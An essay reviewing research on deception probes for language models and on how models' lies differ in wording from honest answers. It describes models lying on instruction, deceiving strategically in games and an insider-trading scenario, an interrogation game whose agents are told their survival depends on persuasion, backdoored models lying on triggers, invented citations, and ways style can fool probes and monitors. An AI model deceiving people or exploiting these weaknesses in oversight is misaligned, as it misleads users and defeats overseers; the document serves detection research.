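# Stylistic markers of lying in language models, and whether deception probes should ignore them

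## Lies, deception probes and the text they are trained on

A deception probe is a small classifier that reads the internal state of a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) as it processes text, and scores how likely the text is to be a lie. Researchers want such probes because a capable model could write a lie that no reader would catch from the words alone. Building a probe requires examples of honest and dishonest answers, which may also differ in style. The dishonest answers may be shorter, contain more hedging, give fewer details or sound more confident. These features of an answer's wording, rather than its claims, are called stylistic markers. A probe trained on such examples may learn to detect the markers instead of dishonesty.

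### Lies, errors and roles

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that a speaker believes is false and makes to someone with the intention that they believe it is true. A lie can therefore turn out to be true. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by saying that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. The comrade happens to be there, but the prisoner has still lied. People can also deceive without saying anything false. For example, a woman whose boyfriend asks if she has seen her ex this week answers truthfully that the ex has had mononucleosis for two weeks, but doesn't mention that she went on a date with the ex last night. Many philosophers call an attempt deception only if it succeeds, while work on AI systems usually counts failed attempts too.

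Nobody can look up what a language model believes, so *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) infers it from consistent answers. It puts a factual question to the model three times without pressure, adds two indirect yes-or-no questions, and treats a stable answer as the model's belief, B. A statement S that the model makes under pressure is a lie if S differs from B and the aim is to have the receiver accept S. If B is false, the model is inaccurate. For example, a model that learned the wrong year for a treaty and repeats it to everybody is making an honest error.

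In practice, studies tend not to test for intent to deceive. Ren and colleagues write it into their scenarios but do not check it case by case. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, leave it out and look for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, do much the same, and note that the ordinary meaning of lying requires more. In this working sense, a lie is a statement that the speaker presents as true but believes to be false. Sometimes the transcript alone is enough to prove a lie, as when a tool reports a failure and the model tells the user that all went well. Other cases require evidence from outside the transcript. For example, a model that denies having a hidden goal is lying only if it has one and knows it.

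It is hard to say whether a model is lying when it says false things in a role-play. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, used a prompt from Ren and colleagues that casts the model as a secret service agent who has a security breach to hide from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that every document was secure, but it surrounded the answer with descriptions of its posture and professional calm. An actor who speaks false lines is not lying, and Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed the scene was real. Shanahan and colleagues (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, go further and treat everything a dialogue agent does as role-play, including deception. In their view, the agent behaves much as a human deceiver would but does not literally intend to deceive.

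*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) uses a different definition of lying for safety reasons. It takes a model's default belief to be whatever the model says consistently across five sampled answers as a plain helpful assistant. Anything that contradicts this belief counts as a lie, even if the prompt makes the model a flat-earther, because the user gets the same wrong information either way. Both definitions are defensible, but the choice determines which examples are labelled as lies, and role-played lies are written in a character's voice.

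### How a probe works

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the network computes a vector of numbers called activations. The 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 has 62 layers, each of which computes 5,376 activations per token. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the idea of training a linear classifier on one layer's activations to find out what information can be read from them with a weighted sum.

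A deception probe needs activations with labels, and the usual source is contrastive pairs: the same question or statement under an honest and a dishonest instruction. Several later papers test or adapt a design of this kind by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, and Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, describe it step by step. One prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world; the other has "deceptive" where the first has "honest". After each prompt the researchers feed in the same sentence, for instance one about the blue whale being the largest mammal, as if the model had written it. They record the activations at every token except the last five. The recording therefore stops before the sentence resolves into a truth or a falsehood, and whatever separates the two classes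 has to come from the instruction. (Cooney and colleagues build their copy a little differently, and train only on the five tokens just before the cut.)

The probe gives each token a score of w·h + b, where h is the token's activation vector, w is a weight vector called the deception direction, and b is a constant. The simplest way to get w is difference of means, which subtracts the average honest vector from the average deceptive one. Logistic regression instead finds the w and b that bring σ(w·h + b), a number between 0 and 1, as close as possible to the labels, usually with a penalty on large weights. One can score a whole answer by averaging the scores of its tokens. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, applies the probe only to the last token, reasoning that the model has by then fully committed to an honest or a deceptive answer.

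Most papers report results as AUROC, the probability that a random deceptive example scores above a random honest one. Suppose two lies score 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest answers score 0.6 and 0.1. The lie scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a value near 0 means that the probe almost always scores honest examples above deceptive ones. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold above which an answer is classified as a lie. On models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to hide something, the instruction-pair probe reached a median AUROC of 0.75, but with a threshold set beforehand on ordinary text, its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on lies and on honest answers) was only 0.52.

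### One label, several differences

Suppose a researcher asks a model how many moons Mars has, once under an honest instruction and once under a dishonest one. The honest answer is "Mars has two moons, Phobos and Deimos, which Asaph Hall discovered in 1877." The dishonest one is "Probably just one, I think." The second answer is false, but it is also shorter (five words against thirteen), contains two hedges and gives no names. The label is 1 for the dishonest answer and 0 for the honest one, so it fits all of these differences equally well.

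A toy case shows how this affects a probe. Let lying shift the activations by α along a unit vector u, and let the short, hedged style shift them by β along a perpendicular unit vector v. If every lie in the training data is short and hedged and every honest answer is long and definite, the difference of means is w = αu + βv. (Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights finds the same direction in this case.) With the long honest answer set to zero, the scores are as follows:

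| Answer | In the training data? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, long and definite | Yes | 0 |
| Lie, short and hedged | Yes | α² + β² |
| Honest, short and hedged ("Two, I think") | No | β² |
| Lie, long and definite ("Mars has one moon, Phobos, which Asaph Hall discovered in 1877") | No | α² |

On the kinds of answer in the training data, the AUROC is 1 whatever the values of α and β. On the other two kinds, the AUROC depends on whether α or β is larger. If style moves the activations more than lying does, the probe ranks every honest mumble above every fluent lie, and the AUROC drops to 0. Adding examples from the bottom two rows would help, but adding more pairs of the original kind would not, because they leave both averages unchanged.

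Real training sets can have the same gap. Kumar built one from 1,000 factual questions, using one system prompt (the standing instruction placed before a conversation) to ask for honest answers and another to ask for deliberately false ones. Kumar concedes that a probe can learn any stylistic difference between the two conditions separately from deception. In 29 to 41 per cent of the "deceptive" examples, the model gave the correct answer despite its instructions. The probe scored these examples like the actual lies, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 for both groups on the two model sizes that Kumar checked. So the probe was responding to something that came with the prompt, whether or not the model then lied. This could be an intention to deceive or just a trace of the instruction.

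Von Klinski and colleagues ran into this problem with their own data, where every false answer followed a persona prompt and every true one followed the default prompt. A probe that did well on this data might have been tracking only the prompt. When they placed both answers after the same persona prompt, two probes that had seemed to work fell below chance.

A text-only baseline, a classifier that gets the written answers but no activations, measures how much the wording gives away. Kumar's baseline counts words, gives rarer ones more weight (a scheme called TF-IDF) and fits a logistic regression to the result. If such a simple method matches the probe, the probe's success is no evidence that it has found anything beyond the wording. A probe that beats this baseline may still be relying on style, because word counts discard word order and most of the tone. On the two larger models, Kumar's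 baseline did worse than chance, which, as Kumar points out, inflates the probe's apparent advantage.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a harder comparison by Parrack and colleagues. They measure how much a monitor, a system that reads transcripts and flags lies, improves when it also receives the probe's scores. A probe that detects only what a good reader would notice adds nothing to the monitor.

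### Whose words, and why the lie

It also matters who wrote the text. On-policy text is text that the probed model generated. Off-policy text comes from another source, such as a person, a template or another model, and researchers feed it to the probed model. Kumar's pairs are on-policy, so the training data includes any stylistic habits the model shows when told to lie. In the blue-whale design, the text is off-policy and identical in both classes, so it contains no differences in length or hedging for the probe to learn.

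Even so, the design may not rule out effects of style. A language model computes its activations to predict the next token, so a prompt to play a deceptive person could add information to them about how such a person would go on talking, even when the words so far are the same.

Off-policy text can also give a probe a shortcut. If the model wrote the lies in a training set but not the honest answers, a probe could succeed by recognising which text the model wrote. Hollinsworth and colleagues guard against this in their training set of 163,016 transcripts by adding off-policy examples to the groups that models wrote. They also control for transcript length and the number of messages.

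Lies also differ in why the model tells them. In instructed lying, the prompt tells the model to lie or to play a liar, as in every pair so far. Safety researchers worry more about strategic deception, which Smith and colleagues define as "systematically attempting to cause a false belief in another entity to accomplish some outcome". A common test casts the model as a trading bot that receives an inside tip. If it trades on the tip, against company policy, its boss asks whether it had inside information. Nobody has told the model to deny this, though Smith and colleagues point out that the scenario is itself role-play and that the model may treat it that way. The pressure prompts of Ren and colleagues fall somewhere between instructed lying and strategic deception. They are meant to get the model to say something false, in a press statement or a grant proposal, by giving it an incentive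 to do so.

Instructed and strategic lies could differ greatly in style. A model told to act like a liar may treat this as an instruction about style and write with the vagueness or bluster of a stereotypical liar, whereas a model that deceives to reach a goal has reason to sound the same as when it is honest. Kumar leaves open whether results on instructed lies carry over to strategic ones, and one reason they might not is that a probe may rely on style.

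One remedy would be to require style invariance, meaning that the score must stay the same when only the wording of an answer changes. In the example of the moons, this would mean removing β from the score and keeping α. But the algebra assumed that lying and style were separate and only happened to coincide in the training data. If a model hedges because it is lying, the hedge is evidence of the lie, and a probe that ignores it loses information. It is therefore unclear whether a probe's score should be independent of style.

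## How the wording of models' lies differs from honest answers

The idea that liars word things differently comes from research on people. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) report that most cues are only weakly connected with lying, though verbal cues, such as the amount of detail, are more informative than behavioural ones. They cite a meta-analysis in which 3,653 trained classifiers averaged 74.4 per cent accuracy. Lies that people mix with truth are harder to detect. For *When lies are mostly truthful*, Loconte and Kleinberg (2025) had 1,042 people write a true account of an event in their lives and a second version containing lies. On average, about a third of the deceptive version was false, and the best classifier reached 64 per cent accuracy. The deceptive versions were longer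 (145 words against 132), but Loconte and Kleinberg suspect that their instructions led people to add details, and one of their tables gives the difference the opposite sign.

### Two early studies of models

In *Linguistic Properties of Truthful Response*, an early search for markers in model output, Lee, Arockiaraj and Jin (2023) computed 220 features, such as the variety of adjectives and the number of named entities, for answers by OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Nobody had given the models a reason to lie, so their false answers were usually mistakes. For the largest model, the strongest correlation between any feature and truthfulness was 0.11 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, and 0.16 on a set of elementary science questions. A correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variance.

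Lee and colleagues also trained a classifier on all 220 features, and it judged 75.6 per cent of the TruthfulQA answers correctly. Guessing "wrong" every time would have scored slightly more, 76.8 per cent, because the model had got 642 of 836 answers wrong. When they trained the classifier on one set of questions and tested it on the other, its accuracy fell to between 23 and 27 per cent. A classifier that called every TruthfulQA answer true would do about as badly, and Lee and colleagues report that theirs often favoured a single label.

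*How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023) used only questions that a model answered correctly under an ordinary prompt, then told the model to lie, so its false answers were lies rather than mistakes. The lies were nearly always plausible. When asked who developed Windows 95, for example, the models named the wrong company rather than something unrelated. GPT-3.5 also stood by its lies in more than 80 per cent of follow-up questions without being told to. The paper did not measure style, but one of its examples places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. A lie of this kind changes one word and leaves the length, hedging and level of detail the same.

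### The RogueAI pilot

The fullest set of measurements comes from *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026), which describes an interrogation game offered to visitors at an Italian science festival for three days. The player questions two agents about an incident, such as an offensive email sent from the festival's account, and then decides which agent to shut down. Both agents run on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but one is guilty and is allowed to lie, while the other is innocent and must tell the truth. The player can ask each agent up to four questions, and neither agent sees the other's answers. Visitors started 467 games and finished 415, which yielded 2,269 answers.

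| Average per answer | Truthful agent | Deceptive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 75.1 | 70.7 |
| Hedging expressions | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Answers with at least one hedge | 16.6% | 29.8% |
| Question marks | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Ellipses ("...") | 0.004 | 0.024 |

All the differences except the last were statistically significant (p < 0.001). Candussio and colleagues then trained a logistic regression on four of these markers (words, hedges, question marks and ellipses), using each agent's averages and the differences between the two agents. In cross-validation, it identified the deceptive agent in 75.6 per cent of games. Question marks had the largest weight, followed by hedges, and word count had the smallest. Choosing the agent that used fewer words identified the deceptive agent in 60.8 per cent of games.

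The players were right in 56.6 per cent of 415 games. The margin of error is about five points, so they may have done no worse than the shorter-speaker rule, but the gap to the full classifier is too large to be chance. Most players focused on what the agents claimed. In 43 per cent of games they asked about specific facts such as timestamps, and in 37 per cent they accused an agent outright. Neither approach was associated with better results, and players who made accusations were right only 50.6 per cent of the time.

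The table may not show how lies generally differ from honest answers. The significance tests assume that answers are independent, but answers in the same game share a scenario, a player and a conversation. The results cover only one model, one language and three scenarios. Candussio and colleagues also labelled answers by the agent's role, and the guilty agent was free to tell the truth, so many of the "deceptive" answers may contain no lie.

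The prompts are a bigger problem. Both included the line "Your survival depends on convincing the detective to keep you on", so even the honest agent had a motive to perform. They also instructed the guilty agent to "divert" if the player asked how it had sent the email, but instructed the innocent one to be transparent and explain anything it left out. An agent that follows the instruction to divert will ask more questions back and give shorter answers whether or not it lies.

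### Length

The deceptive agent's answers were 4.4 words (6 per cent) shorter than the honest agent's. Candussio and colleagues left little room for a larger gap by telling both agents to be concise and capping each answer at 250 tokens. Some of the gap may also come from the honest agent using extra words to explain omissions.

Deceptive models do not always seem terse. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,404 public statements from 150 Chinese-language games of Werewolf, in which twelve models played against each other and secret "wolves" tried to survive the villagers' votes. Three people who did not know the roles rated 392 statements by ordinary wolves and ordinary villagers. They scored the wolves 0.42 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 3, for "overcompensation", which means defending oneself at disproportionate length or in disproportionate detail.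 The comparison adjusts for the length of each statement, so it does not establish that wolves talked more, but it is hard to reconcile with a general rule that deceptive models say less.

### Hedging

Researchers usually measure hedging by counting expressions from a list. Candussio and colleagues used 19 Italian expressions, including *forse* ("perhaps") and *credo* ("I believe"), and counted every match, even inside longer words. Their program therefore also counted *credono* ("they believe"), which is not a hedge. Errors like this probably affect both agents, and the increase from 0.19 to 0.36 hedges per answer is large enough that a fair number of them would not erase it.

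Wolves in the Werewolf games also hedged more, but the difference was much smaller. Cui and colleagues counted matches with a word list per 100 tokens and adjusted for the length of the statement and the model that produced it. Wolves scored 0.059 higher on hedging, or about one extra match in every 1,700 tokens. The gap in the Italian game was about four times as large, at roughly 0.26 hedges per 100 words, though the comparison is rough because the languages and counting rules differ.

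The wolves also used more expressions of both certainty (+0.074) and uncertainty (+0.072). Someone who counted only one kind would conclude that deceptive models sound too sure or unsure, depending on which kind they counted.

Another result from the same games shows that a difference in word counts can depend almost entirely on a single word. Wolves seemed to use more emotionally intense language, and on one measure this was the clearest difference of all. Nearly all of it came from *tai* ("too"), as when a wolf called two matching reports "too much of a coincidence". Without that word, the difference fell from 0.139 to 0.002. The wolf in the example was weighing evidence, and the phrase isn't especially emotional.

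### Specificity

A specific answer gives names, dates and quantities that somebody could check. Researchers can measure specificity by counting these details or by counting the vague phrases used in their place. *Beyond Belief* (2026), a study of how models handle misinformation, counted vague phrases such as "many residents", "some experts" and "in recent months". It asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B for neutral texts and for misinformation on five topics, including health and elections. The phrases appeared between 0.90 and 1.68 times per paragraph of misinformation and not at all in the neutral texts.

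This appears to be the strongest marker in any of the studies, but the evidence for it is thin. Each combination of model and topic had only 18 to 20 neutral texts and 27 to 34 misinformation texts. A count of exactly zero also suggests that the two prompts produced different kinds of writing, perhaps because a story about an invented local scandal has to include outraged residents. The misinformation may also not have been false. The researchers audited the study's main corpus, which they had produced with other models, and found that most of the texts that passed their filter were true or unverifiable. The result therefore shows how these models write when asked for misinformation, which is not quite the same as how they write when they lie.

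Errors can be more detailed than correct answers. GPT-3's wrong answers to Lee and colleagues' science questions tended to contain more numbers and named entities than its right ones. The correlations were weak (up to 0.16), but they went against the assumption that falsehoods are vague.

### Expressed confidence

A speaker can sound sure of a claim without believing it. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) measured belief and commitment separately by having models rate each of their answers twice. "Belief" is how likely the model thinks the answer is to be correct, and "commitment" is how firmly it could defend the answer if challenged. They converted each ten-level rating to a value from 0.05 to 0.95. Another model, GPT-5 Nano, read the reasoning and the answer and decided whether the answer was deceptive.

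Some of the prompts put the model under pressure without asking for a falsehood. On these prompts, with a neutral instruction, deceptive answers from Qwen3-32B and GLM-4.7-Flash scored 0.22 to 0.49 lower on belief than non-deceptive ones, but only 0.02 to 0.18 lower on commitment. Low belief was also better at detecting deception. For Qwen, its AUROC was 0.88 and 0.86 on the two benchmarks, compared with 0.73 and 0.72 for low commitment.

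However, belief is not a stylistic marker, because somebody has to ask for it. The probability a model assigns to its own tokens is another measure of confidence, but it does not appear in the text either. Commitment is closer to what a reader sees. In a blinded test, it tracked how confident the answers sounded to people. When annotators compared two deceptive answers to the same prompt, they said they would sooner follow the one with higher commitment in 78 per cent of cases. So only a small part of the doubt shows in the text.

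The low commitment of deceptive answers is also easy to remove. When Asad and colleagues told Qwen to give false answers that appeared honest, its deceptive answers had an average commitment of 0.44. Adding an instruction to report the highest confidence it could justify raised this to 0.85, while belief stayed near the bottom of the scale. Training can have a similar effect. They also fine-tuned Qwen to choose unethical options, using data that contained no confidence ratings or instructions to deceive. Commitment to its deceptive answers then rose by about 0.1 under the neutral instruction, while belief barely changed.

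Models sometimes report strong belief in their false answers. Asad and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions falsely whenever the user's message contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's name. Two of these models gave their false answers average belief ratings of 0.84 and 0.87, along with high commitment ratings. The training may have changed what the models believed, in which case the answers were errors and not lies. If it didn't, the models were lying and neither rating revealed it.

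In Werewolf, deception was associated with more expressions of certainty. Cui and colleagues also had six models write statements for the same points in the same games, once as ordinary villagers and once as wolves told to talk like villagers. As wolves, the models used 0.164 more expressions of certainty per 100 tokens, more than twice the difference in the real games. Yet the human raters saw no clear difference in how confident wolves and villagers were in the original statements. Either the extra certainty words are too rare to notice, or they don't make a statement sound more confident.

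### Deflection

The deceptive agent in RogueAI asked three times as many questions back as the truthful one, averaging about 1.5 question marks over four answers compared with 0.5. Question marks are an imperfect measure of deflection, since an agent can ask a question to clarify something or change the subject without asking one. The prompts also affect this marker more than any other, because an agent told to divert certain questions is likely to ask some of its own. Candussio and colleagues also describe the deceptive agent as less helpful, but none of their markers measures helpfulness directly.

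The Werewolf data don't include a count of questions. Wolves referred to other players more often than villagers did (+0.147 matches per 100 tokens, the largest difference on any of the word lists), which fits the idea that they try to turn attention away from themselves. But they used no more defensive vocabulary than villagers and were less aggressive. Wolves know who their teammates are, and that alone could change how they talk about the other players.

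### How strong and how stable the markers are

A single answer is weak evidence of whether a model is lying. In RogueAI, about 64 per cent of the answers with a hedge came from the deceptive agent, but 70 per cent of that agent's answers had no hedge. A detector that checked only for hedges would have an AUROC of about 0.57 on single answers. Methods that use the whole text do somewhat better. In the Werewolf study, five language models saw two examples each of wolf and villager statements, then guessed from one statement which role the speaker had. Their accuracy ranged from 60.8 to 70.2 per cent.

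Longer transcripts do not always make liars much easier to identify. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) had GPT-4 Turbo read transcripts of Mafia, a game similar to Werewolf, and name the two mafia members. It got at least one right in 52.3 per cent of games between GPT-4o agents and 58.6 per cent of games between people, compared with 37.8 and 40.3 per cent for random guessing. Kao and colleagues conclude that the models deceive better than people do. But the models wrote about 110 words per message and the people about six, so the two sets of games differ in much more than the players' skill at lying.

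These signals are modest but strong enough to distort the evaluation of a probe. Since each RogueAI game has exactly one deceptive and one honest agent, the classifier's 75.6 per cent is roughly comparable to an AUROC of 0.76. An activation probe that scored 0.75 on these games would do no better than a classifier that counts hedges and question marks. The stylistic signals may be weaker in other datasets, as the poor results of Kumar's word-count baseline suggest.

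None of these studies both confirmed that statements were lies and measured their wording. RogueAI, Werewolf and Mafia label statements by the speaker's role, *Beyond Belief* labels them by the request, and Asad and colleagues rely on another model's judgement. Pacchiardi and colleagues confirmed that the statements they studied were lies but did not measure their style. The figures could therefore overstate the markers of lying, because roles and requests change a model's style in other ways, or understate them, because honest sentences by deceptive speakers dilute the difference.

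The markers are also unstable. Hedging is the most consistent in direction, with deceptive speakers hedging more in both Italian and Chinese, but the size of the difference varies about fourfold. The evidence on length comes from one game whose prompts favoured the result. Vagueness marks misinformation in one study, while numbers and names mark errors in another. Confidence depends heavily on the instructions. Adding one request to the prompt changes whether the same Qwen model defends its falsehoods half-heartedly or with near-total confidence.

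## When a marker is a confound, an effect of lying, or part of the deception

If the lies in a dataset contain more hedges than the honest answers, the extra hedges may come from the prompt, from the model's doubts about the answer, or from the lying itself, or they may be how the model deceives its reader. Whether a probe should ignore hedging depends on which of these is true. The same goes for length, specificity and the other markers.

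### Four relations between a marker and a lie

In an elicitation artefact, the prompt causes both the lie and the marker (lie ← prompt → hedge). A model told to play a shifty liar hedges because shifty characters do, and it would hedge just as much if it told the truth by mistake. Something like this may be why Kumar's probe gave correct answers the same high scores as lies when both followed a prompt to deceive.

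The common cause can also be something other than the prompt, such as uncertainty (false answer ← uncertainty → hedge). A model that is unsure of a date is more likely to get it wrong and more likely to write "I think". Its mistake is not a lie, but a dataset that labels all false answers as lies will count it as one. Uncertainty can also lead to real lies, as when a model that knows it has no answer makes one up.

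A marker is a mediator if lying causes it and the detector responds to it (lie → hedge → probe score). For instance, a model might have learned from human text to phrase statements tentatively when it doesn't believe them. The lie would be at least as convincing without the hedge.

A constitutive marker is itself the means of deceiving. Suppose a shop's chatbot knows that a heater has caught fire in forty homes and tells a customer that "some users may have reported issues". The vagueness is part of the deception rather than an effect of it, so the causal diagram is goal → vague wording → customer's false belief. *Deception in Reinforced Autonomous Agents* (Dogra, Pillutla and colleagues, 2024) studied this kind of deception with a model playing a lobbyist, which reworded amendments to hide which company would benefit. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), some of the prompts used to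 train probes instruct the model to exaggerate or to leave out important details. It would make little sense to train a probe on exaggeration and then require it to ignore how strongly the model states its claims.

### Overcontrol

Statisticians make a similar choice when they decide which variables to hold fixed while estimating the effect of X on Y. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2020), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, call a variable a good control if holding it fixed reduces the bias of the estimate and a bad control if holding it fixed increases the bias. Here X is lying and Y is the probe's score.

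If the prompt causes both the lie and the hedges, it links lying to the score through a path that isn't an effect of lying (lie ← prompt → hedge → score). Holding hedging fixed blocks this path, so hedging is a good control even though it isn't the common cause itself. The same argument applies if uncertainty causes the hedges. Controlling for hedging may not remove all the confounding, because the prompt and the model's uncertainty can also affect the activations without changing the answer's wording.

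A mediator is a bad control because holding it fixed removes part of the effect the researcher wants to measure. In the path lie → hedge → score, that part is the effect lying has on the score through hedging. Cinelli and colleagues add that controlling for a by-product of the mediator also removes some of this effect. For example, a count of hedging words is a by-product of a hesitant tone, so removing the count also removes some of the tone.

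Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026), in *Not always towards the null*, use "overadjustment bias" for cases where adjusting for a variable increases bias. The corresponding mistake in lie detection is overcontrol, which means removing a variable that carries part of the effect under study and so losing real signal.

A small calculation shows what is at stake. Let lies score one standard deviation higher than honest answers on an internal signal of lying, x, and also one standard deviation higher on hedging, y, with independent normal noise in each. If the average scores of lies and honest answers are δ standard deviations apart, the AUROC is Φ(δ/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A probe that adds x and y has δ = √2 and an AUROC of 0.84 on this data. A probe that uses only x has δ = 1 and an AUROC of 0.76. Their results on new data depend on why the training lies contained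 more hedges:

| Lies in the new data | Probe using x and y | Probe ignoring hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge more than honest answers, as in training | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Hedge as much as honest answers | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Hedge less than honest answers, by the same amount | 0.50 | 0.76 |

One would expect the top row if hedging were a stable mediator, and the middle row if it were an artefact of the training prompts. The training data is identical in every row, so a researcher cannot determine which probe to use by analysing that data alone.

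Hedging could still be a mediator in the bottom row, if a model that lies for its own ends suppresses its hedges to be believed. Removing a mediator can make an effect look larger, as Smit and colleagues show with a simulation of education and breast cancer. Educated women have a higher risk overall, by 2 percentage points, although they smoke less, which lowers it. Adjusting for smoking raises the estimate to 13 points, because it removes only the protective part. Similarly, a fixed probe can improve when it loses a mediator that now points the wrong way.

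Whether an adjustment goes too far also depends on the question. Smit and colleagues stress that overadjustment bias exists only in relation to a particular target quantity. A researcher who wants to know whether a probe detects anything beyond wording has good reason to hold wording fixed in the test, even if lying causes some of the differences in wording. But if the goal is to catch as many lies as possible, the researcher needs the total effect of lying, including the part that operates through wording.

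Matching lies and honest answers on style can also create a new bias. Suppose both doubt and lying make a model hedge, and a researcher keeps only the hedged answers. The remaining honest answers are mostly ones where the model was unsure, but the lies include many where it knew the truth. A probe trained on this set could learn to treat knowing the answer as a sign of lying.

Constitutive markers are the hardest to remove without loss. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, studied a related problem in models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They defined a feature's probability of necessity as the chance that the correct label would change if the feature changed. It is zero for a pair of exclamation marks, but high for "not" in "The differential will not grow". To erase a feature, they repeatedly removed whatever information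 a linear classifier could use to detect it in a model's internal representations. Erasing exclamation marks, which they had planted in the data, had little effect on accuracy. Erasing the overlap in vocabulary between the two sentences, which is often necessary for the judgement, caused a large drop in accuracy on the group of examples they reported.

By this definition, the vagueness in the heater example has a high probability of necessity, since the answer stops being deceptive if the chatbot mentions the forty fires. A mediator, like an artefact, has a probability of necessity of zero. For example, "Probably just one moon, I think" is still a lie without the hedges. In the causal model of Joshi and colleagues, words determine the label. That suits their task, but when a model lies, the decision to lie comes before the words. Their measure can therefore pick out constitutive markers but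 can't separate mediators from artefacts.

### Hedges that report doubt

An honest speaker who is unsure should hedge, so a probe that treats hedging as a sign of lying will wrongly flag answers that are candid about uncertainty. The risk is greatest when researchers count every conflict between a model's answer and its internal state as a lie.

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined such conflicts in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two small models that nobody had told to lie. It compared the probability each model gave to an answer with the output of a linear probe trained to recognise correct answers. For example, when asked whether Sting is a police officer, a model gave "yes" a probability of 0.70, while the probe gave that answer a 0.1 chance of being correct. Some earlier researchers had likened such mismatches to deception.

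Liu and colleagues put "deception" in quotation marks and reserved it for cases where the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong. They used "confabulation" for cases where the model gave a wrong answer while the probe was unsure. A third category, "heterogeneity", covered cases where the probe and the model did well on different questions.

On two of the three datasets, the probe and the model rarely contradicted each other confidently, and in most disagreements at least one of them was uncertain. The probes were more accurate than the models' answers (88.6 against 84.1 per cent for GPT-J on science questions), but largely because they were better calibrated, meaning their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. Significant numbers of "deception" cases appeared only on CREAK, a set of true and false claims written by crowdworkers. The models' answers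 there were right only 50 to 51 per cent of the time, and the probe also made many errors. Liu and colleagues suspect that better prompts would have changed the results. Their study didn't measure wording and the models are long out of date, but it shows that a dataset of supposed lies can easily include many uncertain guesses.

Kumar tested a version of this explanation on newer models instructed to lie. He measured uncertainty as entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Kumar reasoned that if probes were detecting entropy, their scores should correlate with it at above 0.8, and their AUROC should fall by more than 0.10 once entropy was statistically removed. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the correlation never exceeded 0.454 and the AUROC never fell by more than 0.004.

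This is good evidence against entropy, but weaker evidence against doubt in general, because Kumar's probe reads only the last token. Entropy there may reflect how the text could continue more than whether the model knows how many moons Mars has.

### Hedges that hide knowledge

A model that knows Mars has two moons lies about its own state of mind if it answers "I'm not sure, perhaps one or two." If it answers "There could be two" instead, it says nothing false but may still be deceiving. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception to include deliberate concealment as well as fabrication, if the aim is to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false.

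The hedge here is constitutive, yet its wording can be identical to that of an honest hedge. What makes it deceptive is the mismatch between what the model says and what it knows:

| | Model knows the answer | Model is unsure |
|---|---|---|
| States the answer flatly | Honest | Overclaims |
| Hedges | Hides knowledge | Honest |

A linear probe cannot separate honest answers from misleading ones using doubt and hedging, either alone or together. Let d be 1 if the model is unsure and 0 otherwise, let h be 1 if it hedges and 0 otherwise, and let the probe's score be w₁d + w₂h + b. The misleading answers, where the model is unsure but doesn't hedge or is sure but hedges, score w₁ + b and w₂ + b. The honest answers, where it is sure and doesn't hedge or is unsure and hedges, score b and w₁ + w₂ + b. The two misleading scores have the same sum as the two honest scores, so no choice of weights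 can put both misleading answers above both honest ones. If the four cases are equally common, the AUROC is exactly 0.5 whatever the weights.

A check for correlations would also miss the problem, because in such data hedging has no overall correlation with deception. Hedging would look like irrelevant style, although nobody could identify the deception without it. Joshi and colleagues trained networks on a synthetic task with the same structure. The seemingly irrelevant feature remained easy to extract from the networks' internal representations, even when it had no correlation with the label.

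A linear probe could still succeed if the model itself computed the mismatch between its knowledge and its hedging, so that its activations contained a direction for something like pretending not to know. Otherwise, the detector would have to combine knowledge and hedging nonlinearly.

### A confident invented citation

When asked for a source, language models sometimes give an author, year, journal and page numbers for an article that doesn't exist. The answer is as specific and confident as a real reference, because a reference has to contain those details. A rule that liars are vague or hesitant would miss the fabrication, whether or not the model is lying.

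The model may be filling in a familiar form without any belief about whether the article exists, which would be close to what Liu and colleagues call confabulation. In that case, the request for a citation causes both the false statement and its specificity. Smith and colleagues similarly warn that training can condition a model to produce falsehoods that have little to do with its beliefs, and compare this to the "deception" of a stick insect. If the model knows that it has no source and invents one to satisfy the user, it is lying, and the precise details are part of the deception because they make the reader trust the citation.

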